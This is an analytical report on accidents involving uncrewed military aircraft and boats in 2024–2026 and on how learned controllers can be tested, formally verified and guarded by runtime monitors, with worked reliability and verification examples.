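*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) describes the jet's new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design, a method engineers usually call dynamic inversion.

A feedback law like the boat's PID controller reacts to errors, and its gains suit a particular speed and weight. An aircraft's control surfaces produce about four times as much force when its speed doubles, so one set of gains won't work across a fighter's range of speeds. The traditional solution is to tune many sets of gains and have the autopilot switch or blend between them. Dynamic inversion replaces much of that tuning with a calculation. The autopilot contains a model that predicts how the aircraft will move for a given control input. It runs this model backwards to calculate the input that should produce the desired motion.

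For pitch, the nose-up or nose-down rotation, the calculation is roughly

control torque = *I* × wanted angular acceleration − torque from everything else

where *I* is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the aircraft resists being rotated. One important part of "everything else" depends on balance. Weight acts at the centre of gravity, and if the wings' lift acts behind that point, it pushes the nose down.

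An imaginary aircraft weighs 50,000 newtons (about 5 tonnes), and its tail is 5 metres behind its centre of gravity. According to the autopilot's model, the centre of gravity is 10 centimetres ahead of the lift. In level flight, the lift pushes the nose down with a torque of 50,000 × 0.1, or 5,000 newton-metres. To keep the nose still, the tail has to push down with a force of 5,000 ÷ 5, or 1,000 newtons.

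Suppose the centre of gravity is really 20 centimetres ahead. The nose-down torque is 10,000 newton-metres, so the tail should push with 2,000 newtons, but the autopilot commands only 1,000. With a moment of inertia of 20,000 kilogram square metres, the unbalanced 5,000 newton-metres produce an angular acceleration of about 14 degrees per second squared. After half a second, the nose is dropping at about 7 degrees a second, although the autopilot commanded no rotation.

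A wrong weight causes a different error. If the model assumes the aircraft weighs 4 tonnes when it weighs 5, the autopilot commands only 80% of the lift needed to stay level. The aircraft starts to fall at a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, and after five seconds it is about 25 metres too low.

Autopilots of this kind normally also include feedback, so when the nose drops unexpectedly, the software increases the tail force. This compensates for small errors in the model, but it takes time, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height to lose. Feedback can also make the nose swing up and down if the aircraft is easier to rotate than the model predicts, because every correction is then too strong.

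Nobody has published the exact fault in the YFQ-42A. "Miscalculation" could mean that someone loaded the wrong figures, that the software failed to update the balance correctly as fuel moved or burned off, or that it put the right figures into a wrong formula. These faults would need different remedies, and an outsider can't tell from the company's description which one it fixed.

### Forty-three flights

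David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft company, told Trimble that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, while the new one had flown "like 43 flights". He gave that number after flying had resumed, so the new autopilot had probably made even fewer flights when the crash happened.

The contrast helps explain how the fault went unnoticed, since a few dozen flights can easily miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions. But it doesn't mean that General Atomics should have kept the old autopilot, whose record is weak evidence of how it would handle a fighter's tight turns. Those 700,000 sorties averaged about 13 hours each, and Alexander said that the drones that flew them don't manoeuvre hard. He described the new software as a fighter autopilot, which has to allow tight turns without overstressing the airframe.

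His explanation is less convincing for this crash. An autopilot that uses weight and balance needs the right values on every flight, even during a gentle climb after take-off. Running the software in a simulator with many fuel loads might have exposed the fault, depending on what it was.

The Air Force treated the loss as an acceptable result of moving quickly. In a statement to Defense One, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, said that the response to the crash supported the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. This is reasonable for an aircraft with nobody aboard, especially as flights of the rival YFQ-44A continued during the pause. But the argument works only if testing comes before the commitment to buy, and the Air Force awarded the production contract in June, about a month after flights resumed. The aircraft has since moved on to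 harder tests, including a missile shot that Airforce Technology reported in December, but this doesn't show that the autopilot is now free of similar faults.

### The boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of a marina in Channel Islands Harbor, California, for a Navy test when the unmanned boat's engine came on. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

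DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy halted the activity and said it was adding safety procedures. It would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command, or confirm the type of boat. Sources told DefenseScoop it was one of BlackSea's GARC speedboats, and Reuters later identified it as a BlackSea vessel.

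The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) states that a human participant sent the command but gives no source, so it is still unclear whether a human sent it.

The boat should not have been able to act on the command, whoever or whatever sent it. Physically disconnecting the engine controls before a tow would make the boat safe even if every computer aboard malfunctioned.

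### One drone boat runs over another

The second accident happened weeks later, in July, during another Navy test off California. According to a Reuters report carried by TRT World, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision and reported that Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive judged from the pictures that the stalled boat was a Saronic Corsair and that a GARC hit it after riding up on a wave.

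The collision happened because the Corsair stopped where it shouldn't have and the GARC didn't avoid it. Public accounts attribute the stop only to a software fault and hardly explain the GARC's failure to avoid the boat. A stationary boat is about the easiest obstacle to predict because its position doesn't change. The GARC may have failed in one of three very different ways. Its sensors may have missed the Corsair, its collision avoidance may have been off, or its software may have detected the Corsair and failed to turn.

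The people at the scene may not have had time to intervene. BlackSea quotes the GARC's range for a speed of 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). At that speed, the boat would have been 340 metres away half a minute before the impact.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a defence company whose software controlled some of the vessels, two people told Reuters. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused the accident. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, and an L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the product's safety.

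The Navy has kept using the boats despite the accidents. In July 2026 a GARC took part in a live-fire exercise off Hawaii in which American forces sank a retired amphibious assault ship. An operator can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar, according to Military Times.

### When two companies' software shares a boat

An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both California accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This is the most specific public explanation, but it relies on one person's account and does not separate the causes of the two accidents.

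This kind of fault is plausible because, on many of these boats, the hull's maker supplies the software that runs the engine and steering, while another company supplies the software that determines where the boat goes. The two programs exchange messages and can conflict even if each meets its own specification.

Suppose that the external software sends a speed ten times a second and the messages suddenly stop. The onboard controller could keep to the last speed it received, in which case the boat runs on with nothing in command of it. Or it could shut the engine down after a second of silence, and the boat might then stop in another boat's path. Each choice is right in some situations, so the companies have to agree on which applies and when. They also have to agree on unusual states, such as being under tow, in which the controller should ignore every speed command. (Nobody has reported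 that either accident happened in exactly this way.)

The Air Force's CCAs have the same division between suppliers. Their A-GRA interface standard removes one source of confusion, but two programs can exchange valid messages and still have conflicting records of what the aircraft is doing. The division also helped after the YFQ-42A crash, because General Atomics could correct its autopilot without anyone rewriting the mission software.

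### The rowing boat near Baltimore

In August 2024, an unmanned boat built by Maritime Applied Physics Corporation, now called BlackSea Technologies, collided with a rowing boat near Baltimore during a test. The Coast Guard said the test required the unmanned boat's anti-collision system to be off.

There can be good reasons for such a test. For example, an automatic swerve would spoil a measurement of how well a boat holds its course. But with the system off, either the water has to be empty or a person has to keep watch, from the boat or an escort, with a way to stop the engine at once. Software and luck are poor protection for a rowing boat in any case, because it sits low in the water, it usually has no AIS transmitter, and the rowers face backwards.

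So the collision was a failure of the test procedure, not of the avoidance software, which wasn't running. A similar failure could happen with any kind of controller.

The testers had not told the Coast Guard about the test beforehand either, and other operators have since made the same mistake. In July 2026 the Coast Guard announced that it had found several unmanned vessel operations in and near major West Coast port approaches that nobody had coordinated with its port commanders, according to Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026). American waterways have no national testing areas for such vessels, according to a U.S. Coast Guard work instruction, although the service can create temporary safety zones. Without one, boats under test share the water with people who may not know about the test.

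In a similar accident on 10 August 2024, a civilian SeaTrac autonomous vessel belonging to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, collided with a 45-foot pleasure craft on Lake Erie. The two were still stuck together when they were towed to shore, according to the agency's initial notice (NOAA, 2024). The Coast Guard asked for details of the autonomous vessel's lights and collision-avoidance system, but the notice gives no cause.

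### Losses in the Iran conflict

On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle made by Anduril for tasks such as seabed surveys and minehunting. Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, quote the Guards as saying they had "trapped" it. A Pentagon spokesperson said an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the area.

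The Iranian and US accounts conflict less than they seem to. A US Central Command spokesman said that the vehicle was "dead in the water" before Iranian forces recovered it, according to Outlook India's *Iran Says It Captured US Submarine Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*. Each side had a motive for its version, since a capture makes Iran look capable and a breakdown lets the US present the loss as bad luck. Neither side explained what had failed, so the cause could have been a flat battery, a flooded compartment, bad software or something Iran did.

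The incident shows that a breakdown in hostile waters can put a vehicle in an adversary's hands. In a steady current of 1 knot, a dead vehicle drifts 24 nautical miles in a day. Iran can now take apart an American machine worth about $2.5 million. The Pentagon described it as an older model without sensitive data or classified sonar, which limits the damage if true. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* notes that in 2022 the Guards seized American surveillance boats made by Saildrone.

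The day after the Dive-LD announcement, Iran released a video that it said showed a Saildrone burning after an attack. An American official replied that "all of our Saildrones are accounted for and fully operational" (Barrett, 2026, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*). Without an independent inspection, this can't be counted as a confirmed loss.

### What the known causes have in common

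The table sorts the accidents by cause.

| Accident | Known or reported cause | Kind of fault | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing boat near Baltimore, August 2024 | Anti-collision system off for a test | Test procedure | Coast Guard |
| SeaTrac and pleasure craft, August 2024 | Not public | Unknown | First notice only |
| Support boat capsized, June 2025 | Accidental command started the engine | Software communication, human error or both | Navy confirmed the command; one anonymous source described the mixture |
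| GARC and Corsair, July 2025 | One boat stalled; the other did not avoid it | Software, communication and human error | Video; one anonymous source |
| YFQ-42A, April 2026 | Wrong calculation of weight and balance | Conventional control software | Joint review by the maker and the Air Force |
| Dive-LD, September 2026 | Unspecified malfunction | Unknown | Pentagon; Iran claims a capture |

The known causes of these accidents are problems in conventional control software, in the connections between programs or in the way people ran the test. No public account attributes any of the accidents to a learned policy.

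Learned policies have had very few chances to cause an accident, so their absence from the table is weak evidence that they are safer. The X-62A's learned agents flew a limited number of sorties, with pilots aboard who could take over, while the racing drone Swift, which was allowed to crash, often did. Judging their safety would require knowing how many hours learned policies have controlled such vehicles.

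Some of the boat accidents may also have involved learned software. "Software failure" can mean anything from a dropped message to an image-recognition network missing a grey hull against grey water. No one has explained why the GARC didn't avoid the Corsair, so a recognition failure remains possible.

The list is certainly also incomplete. The July 2025 collision became public a month later, when Reuters obtained the video, and the GARC breakdown of March 2026 became known through an unnamed source. Official announcements of successes have gaps too. The Central Command statement quoted in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) gives the number of Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas, but not how many set out. The table partly reflects where reporters could find out what happened, since accidents in a Californian marina have witnesses and a boat that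 stops at night in the Gulf may have none.

Replacing hand-written control with learned control would not remove the faults in the table. A network can also be wrong about weight and balance, as Roche and colleagues found when they added a small weight to their underwater vehicle.

Learned control would also make some accidents harder to investigate. Investigators could trace the YFQ-42A crash to one calculation, and engineers could correct it and check the new result by hand. A neural network usually has no single faulty line, so developers would have to reproduce the failure in a simulator and retrain the network.

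## How much testing would show that a controller is reliable?

General Atomics' new autopilot had probably flown fewer than 43 times when it crashed a YFQ-42A. Even if all those flights had gone well, they would have been very little evidence of how often the autopilot fails.

### Counting flights without a failure

Suppose a controller has the same probability *p* of failing on every flight, and that one flight's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, engineers rule out any value of *p* so high that it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

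(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. A tester who always calculates it this way will set it too low at most one time in twenty. Once *n* reaches about 20, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The Air Force counts 21 test flights of the X-62A under AI control. If none of them had a failure, the bound is 13%, so the true failure rate could still be more than one flight in eight. (The Air Force has said only that nobody used the safety switch during the dogfights.)

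To show that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 flights, a team would need about 30,000 flights without a failure. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the wing that flies the X-62A carries out just over 1,900 test missions a year across all its aircraft. At that rate, 30,000 flights would take it about 16 years.

A single failure raises the bound. The calculation then has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

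(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05

| Flights | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| 43 | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

The YFQ-42A crashed once in 43 flights, which gives an upper bound of 10.6% on its crash rate per flight. The true rate could also be much lower, since an autopilot that crashes on average once in 800 flights would have about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 43. So 43 flights are too few to tell whether the autopilot crashes about once in ten flights or once in 800.

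Even the count of 43 flights is uncertain, because the company's president didn't tell Trimble whether it includes flights with the corrected software. Suppose 30 of the flights, including the one that crashed, used the old software and 13 used the corrected version. The bound would then be about 15% for the old version and 21% for the corrected one, rather than 10.6% for both. The corrected version's bound would be higher, despite its having no crashes, because it had only 13 flights.

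### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The formula assumes that every flight uses the same software and that the test flights are a random sample of the flights the aircraft will make in service. Neither assumption holds in practice.

The X-62A team kept changing its flight-critical software over the 21 flights. If every change could have affected safety, each version had only one flight, and one clean flight gives a bound of 95%. Many of the changes were probably harmless, so the right bound is somewhere between 13% and 95%, but nobody outside the programme can say where. The same problem will continue in service. The Air Force wants to install new algorithms on its CCAs rapidly, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026), and every update that changes the aircraft's behaviour weakens the evidence from earlier flights.

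Test results also depend on the conditions testers choose. Suppose a drone boat will meet steep following seas on a tenth of its real missions and will fail on half of those. If the testers go out only in good weather, they may never see a failure, although the boat will fail on 5% of its missions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testing in ideal conditions leads to overestimates of reliability. A team that deliberately tests in worse conditions than the vehicle will normally face can underestimate it.

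Trials may depend on each other too. If a team makes its 21 flights on seven days, and failure depends mostly on the day's weather, the team has closer to seven independent trials than 21, and the bound for seven is 35%.

The calculation does not work against an intelligent opponent, who can deliberately create the situations a controller handles badly. Flights without a failure against one opponent put no upper limit on the failure rate against another who has studied the controller.

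### Simulation and the search for failures

Since nobody can make 30,000 flights with each version of the software, testers look for ways to learn more from fewer flights. By the Pentagon guidebook's estimate, weather, terrain, traffic, enemies and teammates can easily combine into billions or trillions of different situations. Combinatorial testing partly solves this problem by covering combinations of only a few conditions at a time. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or no rain, make just over a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for any two of them. Testing pairs is enough only if failures don't depend on three or more conditions occurring together. That is often a reasonable assumption for ordinary software, but less so for a neural network, whose output can depend on all of its inputs at once.

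Simulation allows far more trials. A million simulated flights without a failure would put the bound at three in a million, but only for the simulated aircraft. To apply the result to the real aircraft, engineers repeat some of the flights and compare the recorded motion with the simulator's prediction. The number of repeated flights limits what this comparison can show. If the simulator and the aircraft agree on all 21 of 21 flights, they could still disagree on up to 13% of flights, and the failures may be among those. Roche and colleagues' simulator predicted that one of their underwater controllers would cope with extra weight, but the real vehicle reached none of its waypoints.

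Most simulated flights are uneventful, so running them at random wastes computing time. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. It earns a reward when the controller fails but loses points for unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable way to cause a failure. Suppose a boat runs aground either after three independent gusts, each with a one-in-100 chance, or after a radar dropout with a one-in-1,000 chance. The three gusts together have a one-in-a-million chance, so a good search would report the dropout, which is a thousand times more likely.

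Müller and colleagues used a related search to look for ship movements that made their collision-avoidance policy fail. Such searches are probably the best way to find faults with little testing. They rely on the simulator reproducing the fault and on the engineers knowing roughly how likely each disturbance is. They don't measure how often the controller fails, and a search may find nothing only because it was a poor one.

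### Importance sampling, worked through

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate. Testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in reality, then correct for this when they calculate the rate.

Suppose a severe squall hits one mission in 1,000, and a boat's controller fails in a tenth of squalls and never otherwise. It then fails in one mission in 10,000. If testers try to measure that rate by simulating 10,000 missions chosen at random, they will see one failure on average, but more than a third of the time they will see none.

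Instead, they put a squall into half of the 10,000 missions. Squalls are now 500 times more common than in reality, so each failure in a squall counts for only 1/500, or 0.002. About 500 of the 5,000 squall missions will fail, and the estimate is

500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, as it should be. The typical error is about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need around 5 million missions to be as precise.

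The estimated failure rate depends directly on the assumed frequency of squalls. If squalls actually hit one mission in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. An enemy's actions may have no stable frequency to assume.

The method also does little to find dangers nobody suspected. In this example, the 5,000 missions without a squall produced no failures, but that result is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000. The testers could therefore miss an unknown fault in good weather that is six times as common as all the squall failures together.

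### Virtual opponents and repeated tests

A real aircraft can also fight opponents that exist only in software, as the X-62A did in its first series of flights. Testers call this live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means people in simulators, and "constructive" means computer-generated forces. According to *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the combination lets testers safely explore failures and damaged or degraded systems.

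This removes most doubts about the aircraft's own motion, because the air and the engine are real. But the test still assumes that the virtual enemy moves as a real one would. If software passes the enemy's position directly to the controller, the test also assumes that the aircraft's sensors would have found the enemy.

After an update, a regression test reruns stored scenarios to check that what worked before still works. A team can also compare the old and new versions. If the two versions behave the same way in 9,988 of 10,000 stored scenarios, engineers can examine the other 12 by hand. These checks are practical when updates are frequent, but they assume that the stored scenarios include the situations the update affects. If a developer keeps retraining a network until it passes a fixed set of scenarios, the network has in effect been trained on the test, and passing is weaker evidence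 that it will work in other situations.

To prevent that, the manual requires independent test data that the developers never receive. It also tells testers to automate regression tests as far as possible and to support monitoring after the system enters service, including ways to go back to an earlier version if the new one performs badly.

Monitoring requires data from the field. The National Academies' committee pointed out that aircraft would have to record what their sensors detected and send it back in a form suitable for retraining, and that many forward bases lack the communications to send it. A submerged vehicle on a long mission would have to store most of its data until it returned.

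### Test policy for learned software

American test organisations traditionally work in two phases. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, and operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can use it to carry out a mission in realistic conditions. An aircraft that fails the second phase goes back to the first. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that this process had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fails for AI, which developers must keep retraining and retesting as conditions change. One person who briefed the committee said of testing AI, "We are not classically trained to do this," and the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for it.

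The Pentagon has published a good deal of guidance since then, but the operational-test manual, as issued in December 2024, states that it "does not apply to reinforcement learning". It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and is due to be updated when test procedures for other methods mature. The manual therefore covers an image-recognition network that finds ships in video, but not a policy trained like the dogfighting agents. The exclusion reflects the testers' lack of settled methods, but it leaves the learned controllers that are hardest to test with the least official guidance.

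Two guidebooks on developmental testing followed in 2025. The Department of Defense published the first, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), in February. The second, the September guidebook on autonomous systems, has a wider scope than the manual because it covers machines that run on hand-written rules as well as learned ones. It states that no single test method can provide enough evidence and recommends combining simulation, mathematical analysis and live tests into one argument that the system is safe and effective. Its guidance is advisory, and it does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success.

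### Cuts to the independent testers

For major weapons, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether such an argument is convincing. Congress set up the office in 1983 to oversee the services' tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shed functions that he considered redundant or that the law didn't require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and deliver weapons faster. The office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the budget cut at almost 80%.

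According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the air warfare team fell from 14 positions to 4 and had 6 by January 2026, while the naval team fell from 15 to 6 and then rose to 8. The January figures for the whole office add up to 45, so the Pentagon has reversed a small part of the cut. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. According to Breaking Defense, some programmes came off the list because they had ended or merged, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

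Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons could reach the troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The office lost expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields, which is especially relevant to vehicles that depend on radio links and satellite navigation. These employees have an obvious interest in their own office, but Robert Behler, who led it during the first Trump administration, also said that 30 people would not be enough for "an enormous job", CBS News reported.

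The office has the least oversight of programmes designed to move fast. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" is a streamlined process that aims to deliver a prototype or a first batch of weapons within five years. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this process to avoid some tests.

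### What the auditors have found

The machines themselves have had less independent auditing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) individually assesses the Navy's medium unmanned vessel and the Orca but not the CCA, though its general finding is relevant to all three. Of 40 programmes that started between 2018 and 2025 on the middle-tier route, which lets programmes start fast, 18 began with immature technology, and the programmes GAO reviewed were ending without a capability that troops could use.

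GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers the Navy's boats and undersea vehicles, is a public version of a classified report from March 2025, so it doesn't assess what the Navy has done since. GAO found that the Navy had finalized all its requirements too early for its two largest projects, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel and the extra-large undersea vehicle. This led to long delays and made the vehicles less relevant by the time they arrived. GAO favours repeated cycles of building, testing and revising, and found that more experiments at sea were helping the Navy work out what it needed.

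Such cycles depend on good simulators, but the Navy lacks a cohesive plan for its digital test tools. GAO warned in January 2026 that without one, the Navy risks not having the infrastructure it says it needs for operational testing of its ships.

### Field early, or test longer?

The Navy has chosen to move quickly with its medium unmanned vessels. Gassler, testifying for the Navy before the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that after years of tests with Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships, industry was ready to go directly to a competitive marketplace without more government-funded prototypes. Josh Richards argues in The Maritime Executive that by regularly working with the vessels alongside destroyers and Marines, commanders can learn what a test voyage can't show them, including how to use a vessel when communications get worse and whether the Navy asked for the right vessel.

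I think the most persuasive argument for early fielding is statistical, because only a fleet can produce 30,000 flights in a reasonable time. If each aircraft flew twice a week, 150 CCAs would reach that number in just under two years, whereas four prototypes would take 72 years.

Those who want longer testing can use the same arithmetic. If the controller fails on 1% of flights, the fleet of 150 would have about 156 failures in its first year, some of them near people. Testing could have ruled out a failure rate above 1% with 300 clean flights, which four prototypes each flying twice a week could complete in under nine months. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that rigorous methods for checking these systems are "more critical than ever" as the technology spreads. A fault that would have destroyed one prototype on a range can ground every aircraft at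 once, perhaps during a war, if it is found only after the fleet is in service.

The two sides are partly arguing about different failures, some common and some rare. A few hundred flights in deliberately bad conditions, with software that is no longer changing, can expose a common fault at little cost, so there is a strong case for flying them before a large fleet operates near people or carries weapons. No affordable test programme will find a fault that appears once in 10,000 flights, so it makes little sense to delay deployment to look for one.

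Learning from the fleet works only if somebody records every failure, the software version and the number of flights, and reports them to people who don't depend on the programme's success. The Navy's published figures for its patrols off Iran include hours and miles but no count of interventions or breakdowns. DOT&E could demand such records, but it now has far fewer people to review them.

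## Can a learned controller be proved safe, or kept safe by a monitor?

Engineers who want stronger assurance than flight tests can give may try to prove mathematically that a network never gives a forbidden output. Or they may accept that the network will make mistakes and run a simpler program alongside it to take over before those mistakes cause harm.

### Checking every input at once

A test tries one input at a time, while a verifier searches a whole region of inputs for any that produces a forbidden output. If the verifier finds one, engineers have a specific failure to study. If it shows that no such input exists, the forbidden output is ruled out even for inputs in the region that nobody tested.

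Such proofs are possible because many networks consist of very simple units. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Once we know which units are on (positive) and which are off, we can treat the whole network as a linear formula, and its lowest value over a region is easy to find.

Take a toy network that sets a boat's rudder according to the crosswind *x*, which can be anything from −10 to 10 metres a second. There is a rock to port, so the network must never steer to port, which counts as a negative rudder angle. It has two ReLUs:

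*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 6)

rudder angle = 5 − *h*₁ + 3*h*₂

A tester who tries winds of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 gets angles of 5, 5, 5, 0 and 7 degrees and finds nothing wrong. A verifier instead checks the combinations of on and off.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Crosswind | Rudder angle | Lowest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −10 to 0 | 5 | 5 |
| On | Off | 0 to 6 | 5 − *x* | −1 |
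| On | On | 6 to 10 | 2*x* − 13 | −1 |
| Off | On | Impossible (below 0 and above 6) | – | – |

The network steers towards the rock in any crosswind between 5 and 6.5 metres a second. If retraining moved the second unit's threshold from 6 to 5, the lowest angle would be 0, and the table would prove that the network is safe in every wind from −10 to 10 metres a second.

Each extra unit doubles the number of on/off combinations, so a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that skips most of them. It guesses a value for every variable in the network, lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs those units one by one. It considers "on" and "off" separately for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. After the algorithm had split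 about 10% of the units in this way, the narrower ranges often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off. In the worst case, the time needed still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried the algorithm on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a 2-gigabyte table. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network covered one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft would be at the same height.

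Each network had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs were the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It chose one of five outputs: "clear of conflict", or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees a second. Testers had checked the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many can miss a fault between the tested points, as the tests at five wind speeds did in the toy example.

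One rule was that a network must never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the rule applied, in a total of just under eight hours. Checking another rule took about 110 hours, and Reluplex ran out of time on four of the 45 networks.

Reluplex also found an input for which one network violated its specification. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice had been "weak left", the network was supposed to report "clear of conflict" or repeat "weak left", but it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

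Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option when the intruder was distant and slow. Thirty-five networks broke it because they strongly favoured repeating their previous advice. The engineers judged that acceptable and decided that the rule was at fault. So a verifier can show that a network breaks a rule, but a person still has to decide whether the rule is right.

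Rounding errors also leave a small gap in the proofs, because Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic. Katz and colleagues listed stronger guarantees against these errors as future work.

Newer verifiers can handle image networks with many thousands of units, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether tiny changes to a picture can change its label. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type most often used for images. It still cites the nine-year-old ACAS Xu result as a sign that the method could work on real networks. Size alone probably wouldn't rule out a proof about a steering policy. The ETH boat's policy has roughly 35,000 weights, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network if the six layers are equal in size.

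### From one answer to a whole encounter

Even if every piece of advice is proved to obey a rule, the aircraft can still collide, because both move after each piece of advice, the network gets new inputs, and a series of individually reasonable turns can bring them together. Closed-loop verification covers the whole sequence. It starts with every position the aircraft could be in, calculates all the advice the network could give and every position the aircraft could then reach, and repeats this until the encounter is over.

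To keep the calculation manageable, the verifier usually encloses the possible positions in a simple shape, such as a box. The box also includes positions that can't occur, and these accumulate with each step. A verdict of "safe" is still reliable, because the box contains every position that can occur, but a warning may be false.

Dividing the region into smaller pieces reduces the false warnings but takes a lot of computing time. Splitting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 100 intervals produces 10 billion pieces. Checking them at 1,000 a second would take nearly four months, and a sixth input would multiply that time by 100.

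Safety can be proved for small systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop proofs of safety for two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that only flies straight. They rounded the aircraft's positions to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to see whether an encounter could lead to one. The generous assumptions strengthen this result, since a real intruder may well fly straight and real sensors are never perfect, though they would have weakened a finding that the prototype was safe.

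A dogfight is much harder to verify than an encounter with an intruder that flies straight. A jet flying at 250 metres a second that can pull 5 g could be more than 200 metres to either side of its current path within three seconds, and the proof has to cover every position in between. Nobody has published a closed-loop proof for the dogfighting agents that flew the X-62A.

### A monitor and a backup

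Runtime assurance avoids having to prove anything about the network. The classic version is the Simplex design, which has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, which normally steers
- a monitor, which checks the vehicle's state many times a second
- a backup controller, simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the vehicle safe from a known set of states
- a switching rule, which hands control to the backup while the vehicle is still in that set

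The switching rule is the hardest part to get right. It has to hand control to the backup before the vehicle reaches the limit, because a vehicle at the limit may be moving too fast for any backup to save it.

Consider a jet that must not go below a certain altitude, the floor. It is descending at 200 metres a second. The backup can give it a net upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, which is roughly a 5 g pull with 1 g used up in cancelling the aircraft's weight. The backup takes half a second to respond. The height needed is

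*v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a* = 200 × 0.5 + 200² / (2 × 40) = 100 + 500 = 600 metres

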